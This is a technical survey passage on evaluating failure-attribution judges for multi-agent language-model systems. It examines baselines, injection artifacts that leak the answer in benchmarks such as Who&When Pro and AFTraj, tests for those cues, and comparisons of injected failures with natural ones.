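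On Aegis too, *Auditing Failure Attribution* found that blaming every agent scores 49.2% on micro-F1, against 50.0% for GPT-4.1, and beats GPT-4.1 on macro-F1. On exact-set accuracy, GPT-4.1 scores 20.7% and blaming every agent scores 1.5%. The micro-F1 of 49.2% implies that only about a third of the agents in the test set are labelled faulty, so the much higher averages in Kong and colleagues' injection plans can't describe those labels.

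### Baselines and averages

An attribution method's score means little without the score of a baseline that doesn't diagnose anything. The natural baseline is to blame every agent when the method predicts a set of agents, and to pick a step at random or always pick the same position when it predicts a step.

The expected accuracy of a random guess is the average of $1/T_i$, where $T_i$ is the number of steps in run $i$. This is higher than one divided by the average length. For example, if one run has two steps and another has ten, random guessing is right 30% of the time, while one divided by the average length of six is 17%. On Who&When Pro's text runs, *ReCast* measured 25.7% for random guessing and 7.4% for always naming the first step.

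Always choosing the last step, without reading the text, can be a much stronger baseline than random guessing. In the smolagents runs, the last step is the labelled one 52.1% of the time. A judge that scored 50% on those runs would look good compared with random guessing but would do slightly worse than this baseline.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* used Who&When to compare Qwen2.5-7B, which read the whole log, with a baseline that used only positions. The model's step-level accuracy was 15.1% and 5.2% on the dataset's two parts, close to the published figures but 0.8 and 6.9 points below the baseline.

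The method of averaging also affects the scores. The official scores for agents, steps and All on Who&When Pro are averaged over frameworks so that smolagents doesn't dominate. Duan and colleagues report that RecordRoute gets the agent, step and mode all right in 77.5% of runs, but its average over frameworks is 63.7%, so it must do worse on some of the smaller frameworks. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers average in the same way.

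### How well methods do on Who&When Pro

*Who&When Pro* reports systematic patterns in how models attribute failures across modalities, protocols and model families. Later tests with newer models quantified some of these differences.

Deng and colleagues compared eight methods that need no training, each with three language models. Their own method, DeFA, first prompts the model to identify which earlier results each step used. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces how their effects spread, and chooses between them. In the sales run, it should connect the file opened at step 2 with the totals at step 8 and the answer at step 12. The table shows exact step-level accuracy on the 300 text failures.

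| Method | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA | 80.3% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| CockpitHAT | 72.0% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Whole log, one prompt | 69.7% | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Step by step | 69.0% | 66.0% | 71.7% |
| Binary search | 64.3% | 68.3% | 70.3% |

The comparison includes four published multi-stage methods besides DeFA, among them CockpitHAT, which has a panel of model-based analysts diagnose the run. With Qwen3.8-Max, all four did worse than a single plain prompt. DeFA led the best other method by 4 to 8 points, but it makes almost nine model calls per run. Its lead was less clear for naming the agent, where it had the highest accuracy with the other two models but tied with the step-by-step prompt on Qwen3.8-Max, at 75.3%.

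Naming the failure mode was much harder. The three plain prompting methods were right in 24% to 28% of cases, and DeFA in 34% to 41%. This may be partly because the categories overlap. Opening the wrong year's file could be classified as a wrong tool parameter, a misunderstanding of the task or inadequate checking, and a judge without examples has to guess how the benchmark separates them.

On a further 70 image and 30 video failures, Qwen3.8-Max with a single prompt found the faulty step in 68.0% of cases, compared with 71.7% on text. With only 100 image and video runs, this difference could easily be chance. The model named the failure mode more often than on text, in 42.0% of cases compared with 26.3%.

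*ReCast* tested methods trained on the benchmark itself, splitting the text failures by task into about 80% for training and the remaining 1,251 for testing. Its own method runs the log through Qwen3.5-27B without asking for an answer, and records the model's internal activations at each step and how far they differ from the average in successful runs. A small network learns from these measurements to rank the faulty step first. ASCon, another trained network in the comparison, learns from the links between agents and steps.

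| Method | Training on Who&When Pro | Exact step-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReCast | Yes | 91.4% |
| ASCon | Yes | 82.7% |
| StepFinder | Yes | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | No | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log | No | 33.3% |
| Random guess | No | 25.7% |

In *ReCast*, Qwen3.5-27B scored 60.3% step by step but only 21.1% on whole logs, which is below random guessing. The whole-log result looks wrong next to the 68% to 72% that Deng and colleagues measured. The samples, models and prompts differ, but the gap is too large for a weaker model to explain convincingly. Duan and colleagues got 62.3%, averaged over frameworks, from Qwen2.5-14B, a model from 2024.

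Step numbering is one possible cause. *ReCast* counts only the model's own actions as candidates, while Deng and colleagues convert every prediction into the benchmark's numbering before scoring it. A judge that identifies the right event but starts counting at a different step would get almost no credit. Whatever the cause, these figures are poor evidence that reading step by step is twice as good.

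RecordRoute nearly matches ReCast's result with a much simpler method. It represents each log entry by its words and short strings of characters, and a linear model learns which entry to rank first. In cross-validation over all 6,257 text failures, it found the exact step 90.9% of the time. Such high accuracy from a word-based linear model suggests that the trained methods' scores depend partly on how injected errors are worded. These scores are therefore hard to compare with those of the judges, which had no chance to learn this wording.

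### Isolating what makes a failure hard to diagnose

Failures seem to be harder to attribute in long logs. With GLM-5.2, DeFA's accuracy on Who&When Pro was 80.3% overall but 67.6% for runs of six to eight steps, where the best other method fell to 49.3%. On Who&When, DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps.

Length may not be the cause, because the longer runs also come from different tasks and frameworks. Every ALFAgent run has 30 steps, yet *Auditing Failure Attribution* found that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 each identified the exact step in 56% to 59% of the runs. Most methods using GLM-5.2 scored lower than that, even on the runs of six to eight steps.

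Fault injection allows a fairer test. An experimenter could measure the effect of position by injecting the same kind of error at steps 2, 5 and 8 of one successful run and comparing how often a judge finds it. They could measure the effect of length by leaving the error in place and adding harmless steps around it. They could also pad a natural failure with extra steps, but moving its error would create a new, injected failure.

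Users of Who&When Pro can't easily make the first comparison from the published data. *CatchBench* left the benchmark out of its tests partly because the dataset cards don't identify which failures start from the same successful run. Failures that share most of their text also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so the margin of error is wider than 6,257 independent failures would give. Duan and colleagues put all failures with the same task question into the same fold, which prevents related runs from being split between training and test data but doesn't make them independent.

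*Auditing Failure Attribution* removed the agent's written reasoning from the ALFAgent logs but left the actions and the position of the error unchanged. The three judges' accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points, to between 11% and 15%. A developer who doesn't log the agents' reasoning is therefore unlikely to get the accuracy that a benchmark reports for logs that include it.

However, more text doesn't always help. Duan and colleagues kept RecordRoute's choice of agent and step fixed and changed only the text its classifier read to name the mode. RecordRoute got the agent, step and mode all right in 69.3% of runs when the classifier read the whole log, and in 77.5% when it read only the chosen entry, which typically contains about a fifth of the text. The classifier may have confused the error with its later consequences, which appear in the rest of the log.

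## Checking whether the injection itself gives the answer away

The success of RecordRoute's word-based linear model suggests that something in Who&When Pro's injected steps reveals that they were injected. An injection can mark its step in at least four ways, which the table illustrates with a hypothetical collection of failures made from runs like the sales example.

| Mark | How it could arise | Rule that would exploit it |
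|---|---|---|
| Wording | The searcher follows a hidden instruction and defends its choice of file in unusual words | Pick the step that sounds most like known injected steps |
| Missing reasoning | The log keeps the agents' reasoning up to the error but not after it | Pick the last step with reasoning |
| Position | The experimenter always corrupts step 2 | Always answer "step 2" |
| Format | The model that writes the error uses plain text where the searcher normally writes code | Pick the step that looks different |

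None of these rules requires knowing that the question was about 2024. A method that relies on them can score well without comparing the faulty step with the rest of the run. It would be of little use on a natural failure, where the searcher opens the wrong file but its message has the usual wording and format.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (October 2026), Tianyang Xu and Jing Gao propose four tests to detect whether the injection itself gives the answer away, and apply them to Who&When Pro, Aegis and AFTraj. The tests need no new labels, and all the experiments took about 20 GPU-hours.

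### Restrict the input

Can part of the log predict the label? To find out, the tester gives a simple predictor only that part, such as the positions of the steps, the names of the agents, or the text of one step at a time. Most of Xu and Gao's predictors score each step separately and choose the highest score:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{1 \le t \le T} s(x_t, t, T),$$

where $x_t$ is the text of step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The score $s$ can't depend on the text of any other step. If $\hat{t}$ is usually the labelled step, a high score on the benchmark doesn't show that a method compared steps.

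The text classifier was a logistic regression on word counts, with more weight on words that appear in few steps. It was trained on some tasks and tested on others. Two agent systems in Who&When Pro, ALFAgent (which plays a text game) and smolagents (which writes code), record the agent's reasoning at each step. The table shows how often the classifier found the faulty step.

| What the classifier reads in each step | ALFAgent (311 failures) | smolagents (3,276 failures) |
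|---|---|---|
| All the text | 100% | 91.9% |
| Only the reasoning | 100% | 95.2% |
| All the text except the reasoning | 21.2% | 72.1% |

GPT-4.1 read whole ALFAgent logs and found the faulty step in 58.8% of them. It found the step in 50.8% with the benchmark's own prompt, which also requires it to name the agent and the error mode. The comparison shows that a method can get a perfect score on ALFAgent without diagnosing anything. GPT-4.1 had no training on these labels, so the comparison doesn't show that counting words is a better way to diagnose failures.

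In ALFAgent, the words that most strongly indicated an error were "already", "can", "keeps", "so" and "now". Agents often use them at the injected step to claim progress they haven't made. In one run, an agent still looking for a book writes, "The drawers have already been checked, and the book has been accounted for". Other injected steps start with a stock phrase such as "Repetitive loop". When Xu and Gao deleted these phrases and retrained the classifier, it still found 98.4% of the errors.

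In the smolagents logs, the reasoning never contains a block of Python code at an injected step, but it does at 45% of the earlier steps. Removing all code from the reasoning raised the classifier's accuracy from 95.2% to 96.2%, so it was relying on the wording rather than this difference in format.

ALFAgent has a second cue to the faulty step. Its runs continue after the injection, but the new steps contain no reasoning. Choosing the last step with reasoning therefore finds the faulty step in 310 of the 311 failures (99.7%). The remaining failure contains no reasoning.

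In most of the other systems, position is a better cue. For each system, Xu and Gao used the training tasks to choose between always naming the last step and always naming the one before it. This rule was right on 51.4% of all text failures and 78.8% of those from MathChat, but on only two of the 311 from ALFAgent. Finding no position cue in one system therefore doesn't rule one out in the others.

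A step's position can also predict the labels of natural failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* examined customer-service agents that failed without injected faults. On three of five sets of failures, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Many of these agents had given up, and the labelling rule treated the step where they gave up as decisive. When a replay could confirm that a particular step had made success impossible, position rules did little better than chance.

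### Move the cue

A cue can exist without a judge using it. To find out whether a judge does, the tester changes the cue, leaves the error in place, and checks whether the answer changes. Let $f(\tau)$ be the step that the judge names in log $\tau$, $c(\tau)$ the step that the cue points to, and $m(\tau)$ the edited log. The follow rate is

$$\mathcal{F} = \Pr\big[f(m(\tau)) = c(m(\tau)) \;\big|\; f(\tau) = c(\tau),\; c(m(\tau)) \ne c(\tau)\big].$$

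It is the share of logs in which the judge's answer moves to the cue's new step, counting only logs where the judge originally named the cue's step and the edit moved the cue.

Xu and Gao tested this on ALFAgent, where every log has 30 steps. They used DeepSeek V4 Pro to write a sentence of reasoning for each empty step after the error, so the reasoning ran to step 30. The model's input didn't identify the wrong step or include the reasoning at that step. An automatic check confirmed that the new sentences contained no words such as "error" or "wrong".

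Before the edit, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 together had correctly named the last step that contained reasoning 361 times. After the edit, none of those answers changed to step 30. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points and Claude's by 9.0, so neither judge seems to depend much on where the reasoning stops.

Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two small models on ALFAgent's labels, training each twice with different random seeds. They tested the models only on tasks left out of training.

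| Model | Before training | After training | After training, with the added reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.5% | 100% and 99.7% | 2.3% and 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.4% | 99.7% and 99.7% | 64.0% and 68.8% |

On the original logs, the trained models beat GPT-4.1 by about 41 points. With the added reasoning, they lost between 31 and 99 points, although the error was still at the same step and in the same words.

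The added text may be distracting in itself, although it lowered the untrained Qwen3-8B's score by only 4.5 points and that of the word-count classifier, which can't detect where the reasoning stops, by 9.0 points. In another control, Xu and Gao added the same generic sentence to every step before the error, which didn't change where the reasoning ended. The scores of the two models they tested did not fall. Adding the sentence after the error lowered the four trained models' scores by 1 to 59 points.

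The follow rate alone would not have revealed this problem. At most 8.4% of a trained model's answers moved to step 30, because most of the wrong answers were other steps after the error. A tester therefore also needs to measure the loss of accuracy.

Keeping training and test tasks apart didn't stop the models from learning the cue, because the experimenters had made the failures in both sets the same way. *ReCast* also splits the failures by task, so memorised tasks can't explain its high accuracy, but learned cues still could. Xu and Gao did not test ReCast or RecordRoute, so it is unclear how much either depends on such cues.

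Wording can't be moved to another step in the same way, so Xu and Gao had DeepSeek paraphrase the reasoning at the faulty step and, as a control, paraphrase the step before it. Neither paraphrase changed GPT-4.1's or Claude's accuracy by as much as two points, and the two trained models tested this way were equally unaffected. These models don't seem to need the exact phrasing. But the paraphrases kept the agent's claims, so a judge could still have recognised the error from a strange claim in a single step.

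### Score the judge where the cue fails

If a cue predicts only some of the labels, the tester can look at how the judge does on the rest. The judge's accuracy on the failures that a cue-only predictor gets wrong is its residual accuracy. Let $G$ be the share of all failures that the judge gets right and the predictor gets wrong, and $L$ the share for which the reverse is true. Then

$$\text{judge's accuracy} - \text{predictor's accuracy} = G - L.$$

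The tester should report both $G$ and $L$. For example, on the DeepVideoDiscovery video failures in Who&When Pro, always naming the last step was right in 123 of 168 cases. Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 identified 27 of the other 45, a residual accuracy of 60%, which on its own looks like real diagnostic skill. But GPT-4.1 also missed 39 of the failures that the rule got right, so its overall accuracy was 66.1%, lower than the rule's 73.2%.

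In EVA, every labelled error is at the last step or the one before it. GPT-4.1 named the last step in 744 of 748 failures, so its accuracy (53.6%) was nearly the same as that of a rule that always names the last step (53.5%). GPT-4.1 found only two of the 348 errors at the second-to-last step. Averaged over the two systems, the rule scored 63.3% and GPT-4.1 scored 59.8%.

This test doesn't help with ALFAgent, because the word-count classifier gets every failure right and the rule about missing reasoning gets only one wrong. In smolagents, the classifier is right on 95.2% of the 3,276 failures and misclassifies about 160. A dataset builder who kept only the failures without a usable cue would have to discard almost all the failures from these two systems.

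### Change the metric or the mix

The last test keeps all the predictions but scores them differently. On Aegis, a rule that blames every agent nearly ties with GPT-4.1 on micro-F1 but does far worse when a prediction must match the exact set of labelled agents. The rule finds 70.2% of the labelled agents, which raises its micro-F1 even though only 37.8% of the agents it blames are labelled faulty.

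Xu and Gao found that 417 names in the labels match no agent in the corresponding log, so even blaming every agent misses some of the labelled ones. In 275 cases, the name differs only in capital letters or surrounding spaces. The table shows the scores before and after they corrected these.

| | Micro-F1, original names | Micro-F1, corrected names | Exact sets, original names | Exact sets, corrected names |
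|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 67.3% | 20.7% | 23.0% |
| Blaming every agent | 49.2% | 62.9% | 1.5% | 3.5% |

Spelling problems therefore caused part of the apparent tie on micro-F1, though GPT-4.1's lead is still much clearer on exact sets. The correction also shows that nearly half of the agents in these logs are labelled faulty, not a third as the original scores suggested.

The tester can also change how much each group of failures counts. On AFTraj, for example, the ratio of injected to natural failures determines which method ranks first.

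### A trace of the injection or a plain mistake?

The word-count classifier may succeed because the text contains a trace of how the experimenters injected the error, or because the text states the mistake so plainly that a careful reader could spot it from that step alone. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests can't separate these two explanations.

Some ALFAgent errors fit the second explanation. One agent, asked to put a cellphone in a desk, reasons that the cellphone is "functionally the same kind of small handheld media device as a CD" and picks up a CD. This reasoning sounds wrong even without the rest of the log, and a judge that flags it has found a genuine error.

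Others look more like traces of the injection. In one looping error, the agent's entire reasoning is "Repetitive loop: repeating 'go to drawer 1' 3 times", which reads like a description of the planned fault. In seven failures with the error at step 1, the reasoning begins "No prior actions to repeat". The agent was probably told to repeat an earlier action when there wasn't one.

GPT-4.1 found only 8 of the 53 looping errors, compared with 175 of the other 257 errors with reasoning. If the looping errors were plain mistakes, we might expect it to find them easily, although it may also have disagreed with the labels about where a loop begins. We still don't know whether the injection gives the answer away for most of the ALFAgent errors or for smolagents.

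A sham injection could help show whether a classifier is detecting mistakes or the injection procedure. The experimenter would add an instruction at a random step, with the same form and length as a real injection, but ask for something correct, such as checking that the sales file is from 2024. A classifier trained on real injections is detecting the procedure if it also flags the sham ones, and is more likely to be detecting mistakes if it doesn't flag them. Xu and Gao did not run this control.

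The difference between plainly stated mistakes and traces of the injection matters most for training. A model that learns to notice plainly stated mistakes may find similar ones in natural failures, but natural failures contain no injection traces. Both are a problem for a benchmark meant to test whether a judge can compare steps.

### Checks for a new dataset

Someone who has made several thousand labelled failures could check them in this order:

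1. **Names and numbers.** Confirm that every labelled agent appears in the log and that labels and logs number the steps in the same way.
2. **Position.** Test rules that always name the first, middle or last step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing the best rule on half of the runs, scoring it on the other half and repeating this over many random splits. A method's score is then its accuracy minus that of the best rule, with a margin of error.
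3. **Format.** Compare the injected steps with the steps before and after them, looking for empty fields and for differences in length or layout.
4. **Wording.** Train a classifier that reads one step at a time and test it on unfamiliar tasks. Do this separately for each agent system, and for the reasoning, actions and tool results.
5. **Use of the cue.** Move or reword any cue that turns up, then re-test both the judges and the models trained on the dataset.
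6. **Scoring.** Report exact-set accuracy if runs can have several faulty agents, and give separate results for each system and source of failures.

Experimenters have tried all of these, but mostly on one or two datasets. A check that finds nothing also needs testing, because it may be unable to detect a cue. *CatchBench*, a benchmark for auditing agents, provides an example.

One dataset records, for successful coding runs, which earlier step each step depends on. In the clean runs, a step that uses a file always points to the most recent earlier step involving that file. Each injected fault redirects or deletes one of these links. A rule that checked only for broken links found all 188 injected steps and flagged none of the 188 clean versions.

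They tried again with customer-service runs, this time changing a value in a tool call and recomputing all the links from the edited log, as they would for an unedited run. On 614 injected runs, six checks for leftover cues scored close to chance. They then planted obvious cues to test the checks, but could confirm that only three of the six detected them. They therefore left open whether the new dataset was free of cues, and neither dataset counts as evidence in the benchmark's results.

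Clean controls are another safeguard. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built 637 pairs, each with a faulty and a clean version of the same episode. Their score is the detection rate on the faulty versions minus the false-alarm rate on the clean ones, so a verifier that flagged everything would score zero. Their verifier, Sauron, detected 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean versions.

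But if the experimenter edits only the faulty version, a verifier could still get a high score by detecting signs of editing. Using a sham injection as the control would also guard against this.

### Ways to remove cues

Xu and Gao made several of the changes below to find out what their classifier relied on. Their results also show how well each of those changes would work as a repair.

| Change to the logs | Tested? | Result |
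|---|---|---|
| Delete stock phrases | Yes, on ALFAgent | The classifier still finds 98.4% of the errors |
| Paraphrase the reasoning at the faulty step | Yes, on ALFAgent | It still finds 95.8% |
| Remove code from the reasoning | Yes, on smolagents | It still finds 96.2% |
| Add reasoning after the error | Yes, on ALFAgent | The reasoning no longer stops at the error, but the classifier still finds 91.0% |
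| Remove all the reasoning | Yes, on both | The classifier falls to 21.2% on ALFAgent and 72.1% on smolagents |
| Change a value and rebuild everything derived from it | Yes, in *CatchBench* | Six checks near chance, only three of them shown to work |
| Regenerate every later step | Used, but without a published test for cues | Unknown |
| Rewrite every step, including unaffected ones | No | Unknown |
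| Spread the errors evenly over positions | No | Unknown |

Of the changes to the ALFAgent logs, only removing the reasoning greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy. However, this also makes judges much less accurate, because the reasoning contains much of the evidence they need. Adding reasoning after the error is a more promising way to remove that cue, but Xu and Gao used it only for testing. They didn't train a new model on the repaired logs to see whether it learned to compare steps instead.

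Regenerating every later step should prevent a sudden change after the error if the new steps record the same kinds of information as the old ones. ALFAgent continued after the injection, but without its reasoning. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) edits one call in a correct sequence of tool calls and replays the whole sequence in a fresh environment, which produces new tool results and step numbers throughout.

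The injected step can still be recognisable after such a replay. In Mohammadi's injector, the wrong-tool fault always occurs at step 2. Another fault adds one of four fixed sentences to the reply, such as "A replacement has already been dispatched and arrives on Tuesday." A model trained on these failures could learn the position and the sentences. Both would be simple to vary, though fixed faults may be good enough for testing judges that never train on the data.

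An injected error can stand out because the model that wrote it has a different style from the agents that wrote the rest of the log. Having one model rewrite every step, including those the error doesn't affect, gives the whole log the same style. Rewriting only some steps could create a new cue. When Xu and Gao paraphrased the step before the error, their classifier made three mistakes in 285 logs, and each time it labelled the paraphrased step as the error.

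Rewriting can also change the facts. When Xu and Gao compared 60 of their paraphrases with the originals, 56 had the same meaning and four differed slightly. Anyone rewriting whole logs would need to check that dates, file names and figures are unchanged, since these are the evidence for the error. In the sales example, a paraphrase that dropped the 2023 dates from step 11 would make the failure impossible to diagnose.

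Experimenters could also get the error without writing it, by running the searcher many times from step 2 with its normal prompt and keeping a run in which it opens the 2023 file by itself. The error would then be in the searcher's own words. This could take many attempts if the mistake is rare, and experimenters would have less control over the kind of error.

After any repair, the experimenter should retrain the one-step classifier on the new logs. Xu and Gao's 95.8% for paraphrased errors comes from a classifier trained on the original wording, and one trained on the paraphrases might do better.

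## Comparing injected failures with natural ones

A dataset can pass every check for cues and still contain failures unlike those agents produce on their own. For example, an experimenter might inject the wrong year's sales file in natural wording and at varying steps, with nothing to mark it as injected. If search agents rarely open the wrong year's file on their own and mostly fail because a website won't load, a method's success on the injected failures is weak evidence that it would work on natural ones.

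### What to compare

"Realistic" is too vague to test because it covers at least seven properties of a failure, and injected failures can match natural ones on some of them but not others.

| Property | What to record for each failure | How to compare the two sets |
|---|---|---|
| Type of error | Its category, with one taxonomy for both sets | Distance between the two mixes of categories |
| Position | The number of the faulty step, divided by the length of the run | The two distributions, or how often the last step is the faulty one |
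| Wording | The text of the faulty step | Whether a classifier can tell injected steps from natural ones |
| Visibility | Whether the log contains an error message or other explicit symptom | Share of silent failures |
| Distance | Steps from the error to its first visible effect, and to the failure | The two distributions |
| Number of errors | Every mistake in the run, not only the labelled one | Share of runs with more than one |
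| Chance of recovery | How often the agents succeed when restarted just after the error | Average success rate |

Whoever assigns the categories shouldn't know which failures are injected. The test of wording also needs a control, because the injected and natural failures may come from different agents or tasks. If a classifier can tell the two sets apart just as easily from their ordinary steps, the injection isn't the reason their wording differs.

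Always naming the last step as the error is correct for 12% of the natural failures in the hand-crafted part of Who&When and 52% of the injected smolagents failures in Who&When Pro. The two sets also differ in frameworks and tasks, so injection may not be the only cause of the gap.

Experimenters can also measure how many natural errors their injector can produce. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, did this for small models that multiply four-digit numbers. They collected 100 runs in which a model made its own mistake, cut each run just before the mistake, and drew 10,000 injected errors at that point. In 95% to 99% of the runs, depending on the model, at least one injected error was identical to the model's own.

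That test is generous because it allows 10,000 chances to match each error. After training on injected errors, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of injected mistakes in multiplication but only 20% of natural ones, even though the injector covered 99% of the model's natural errors. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to their injector placing errors at random, whereas a model makes particular mistakes in particular situations. Two sets of failures can therefore match on each property in the table and still differ in how those properties combine.

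### Injected faults and real incidents in data pipelines

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) compares several of these properties at once, but in a neighbouring field. It presents a benchmark in which an AI agent has to find the fault in a data pipeline, the chain of tables and calculations behind a company's reports. In one case, an outdated exchange rate makes a dashboard show revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error message. Because the agent diagnoses the failure but doesn't cause it, the comparison can help show whether injected faults are a fair test of diagnosis, but not whether they resemble agents' mistakes.

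They compared their injected faults with ten real incidents. Each incident had a reproducible state before and after its repair, so the repair identified the cause. To compare the types of fault, they used the total-variation distance. If $P(e)$ is the share of type $e$ among the injected faults and $Q(e)$ its share among the real ones, the distance is

$$d(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_e |P(e) - Q(e)|.$$

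The distance between the injected and natural mixes of error types is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no type in common. Suppose half of the injected errors in a collection are wrong files and half are calculation errors, while the natural errors are 70% wrong files, 10% calculation errors and 20% misread questions. The shares differ by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, and the distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.4. At least 40% of the injected errors would have to be of a different type for the mixes to match.

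For *DataTrace*, the distance was 1.0. The injected faults were mostly structural, such as duplicated keys or renamed columns, while nearly all the real incidents were logic errors, where the query ran correctly but didn't compute what the business wanted. The distance for visibility was 0.67. Kwok and colleagues class symptoms only as explicit or silent, so the shares of silent failures differed by 67 percentage points. The number of links between the fault and its symptom also differed clearly.

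A distance of this kind depends on how fine the categories are. Aegis, for example, has about ten percentage points more inter-agent misalignment than the natural failures behind MAST. The distance is therefore at least about 0.10 with MAST's three broad categories, and using the 14 modes instead can't reduce it. Even a distance of zero wouldn't show that an injected error reads like a natural one of the same type.

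The models ranked in the same order on injected and natural failures, although the two sets had no fault types in common. The table shows how often each model identified the right cause. Kwok and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 40 real incidents, a wider set of injected faults and three newer models.

| Model | Injected faults | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| *Ten incidents* | | |
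| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| *Forty incidents* | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0% |

This is weak evidence that injected faults rank models correctly. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated tests would agree by chance one time in six. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini also differ so much in general ability that almost any test of skill would rank them in that order. A more useful test would compare models of similar ability, since those are the ones a developer needs a benchmark to separate.

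Ten incidents is a small sample for the other finding too. If a quarter of all real incidents were of types the researchers injected, a random sample of ten would still include no incidents of those types about 6% of the time. Each model attempted each incident twice, but this doesn't make the sample of incidents any larger.

The larger comparison strengthens the case less than its size suggests, because the order of the last two models depends on DeepSeek V4 Flash solving two of 40 real incidents and Gemini solving none. Scores also differed greatly between injected faults and real incidents. Anyone relying on the injected faults would expect DeepSeek to solve about two in five real incidents, when it solved one in twenty, and would underestimate GPT-5.6 Sol.

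The visibility of faults may be one reason why scores on injected failures don't carry over to natural ones. Across seven models, agents made 75 correct diagnoses of injected faults after inspecting less than half of the relevant evidence. All 75 were for faults with an explicit symptom, such as an error message naming the missing column. For silent faults, agents had inspected at least half of the relevant evidence in all 105 correct diagnoses. Good guesses therefore raise scores on an injected set with many explicit symptoms, but they would rarely work on real incidents with silent faults.

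### The mix of failures in AFTraj

*Auditing Failure Attribution* has the best available comparison for agents' own failures, because the AFTraj test set includes both 108 injected failures and 55 natural ones. A method reads each run one turn at a time and is counted as correct only if its first alarm identifies the labelled turn.

Four of the six methods are general language models used as judges. The other two are classifiers that Xu and Gao trained on AFTraj's other tasks. The word classifier uses only the current turn, while Probe uses the internal activations of Qwen3-8B after the model has processed the run so far.

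| Method | Injected | Natural | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Probe | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.0% | 58.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.9% | 50.9% | 35.0% |

Qwen3-8B did best on natural failures and Probe was second to last, even though the last column makes Probe look like the best method and Qwen3-8B like one of the worst.

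The overall ranking depends on the share of injected failures in the test. Call this share $w$. Probe leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 13.9 points on injected failures and trails it by 23.6 points on natural ones, so they are level when

$$13.9\,w = 23.6\,(1 - w), \qquad w = \frac{23.6}{13.9 + 23.6} \approx 0.63.$$

Injected failures make up 66.3% of AFTraj's test set, just above the point where the two methods tie, and Probe gets 101 answers right to DeepSeek's 99. With equal numbers of injected and natural failures, DeepSeek would lead by 4.9 points. The 95% interval for the tie point runs from 38% to 92%, so the test can't establish which method is better on AFTraj's own mix.

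No value of $w$ is right for an overall score, because the dataset's mix reflects how easily its makers could produce each kind of failure. A system in ordinary use has no injected failures, so its developer should look at the natural column, although the 55 failures there are too few to separate the four judges.

### Injected errors or different tasks?

The table doesn't prove that injection caused the difference, because AFTraj's injected and natural failures come largely from different tasks. If coding errors, all of which are injected, are easier for a classifier to find, the classifier will score higher on injected failures even if they are perfectly realistic. Injection is therefore confounded with task, meaning that the two vary together and the comparison can't separate their effects.

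Comparing injected and natural failures within one task type reduces the problem. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Xu and Gao report for each task type and source.

| Task and source | Failures | Word classifier | Probe | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, injected | 37 | 24 | 35 | 14 | 20 |
| Maths, injected | 49 | 39 | 39 | 29 | 39 |
| Maths, natural | 9 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
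| General, injected | 22 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| General, natural | 46 | 11 | 17 | 25 | 25 |

On general tasks, the word classifier's advantage on injected failures shrinks from 45.7 points to 12.5, and Probe's from 46.9 to 8.5, so much of the original gap seems to come from the tasks. With so few failures, both remaining differences could be due to chance.

The maths failures suggest the opposite. Both classifiers found 39 of the 49 injected errors and none of the nine natural ones, a difference far too large to be chance, while GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both kinds of error. The type of task can't explain this, but the training data might, because most of AFTraj's maths failures are injected and the classifiers had few natural examples to train on.

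Xu and Gao removed that imbalance in a further experiment. They trained separate classifiers on 148 injected and 320 natural failures, all from general tasks. One classifier used the words of each turn, and another used only the turn's structure, such as its position, its length and the agent's role.

| Classifier | Injected | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Structure only | 44.6% | 63.1% |
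| Always the same turn | 40.5% | 34.4% |

Word features clearly outperformed structural features for injected errors but not for natural ones. This is the study's best evidence that the two kinds of error differ in wording, because the type of task is the same and each classifier was trained only on its own kind of error.

The natural labels are also easy to predict, though. A classifier given almost no information about what the agents wrote predicted 63% of them correctly. A panel of GPT-5.4 calls chose these labels, and it may have tended to attribute failures to certain roles or points in a run. If so, the judges' good results on natural failures could partly reflect agreement among language models about where to attribute failures. A fairer comparison would use natural failures with labels confirmed by re-runs, and would inject errors into successful runs of the same tasks by the same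 agents.

### Several small errors

Some natural failures have no counterpart among runs with one injected error. Suppose the South outsold the North by 3 million euros and the agents make three small mistakes. The searcher uses a preliminary file, the analyst leaves out late orders, and the planner subtracts returns twice. Each mistake takes 2 million off the South's lead. Any one of them alone would leave the South ahead, but together they put the North ahead by 3 million, and the agents answer "North".

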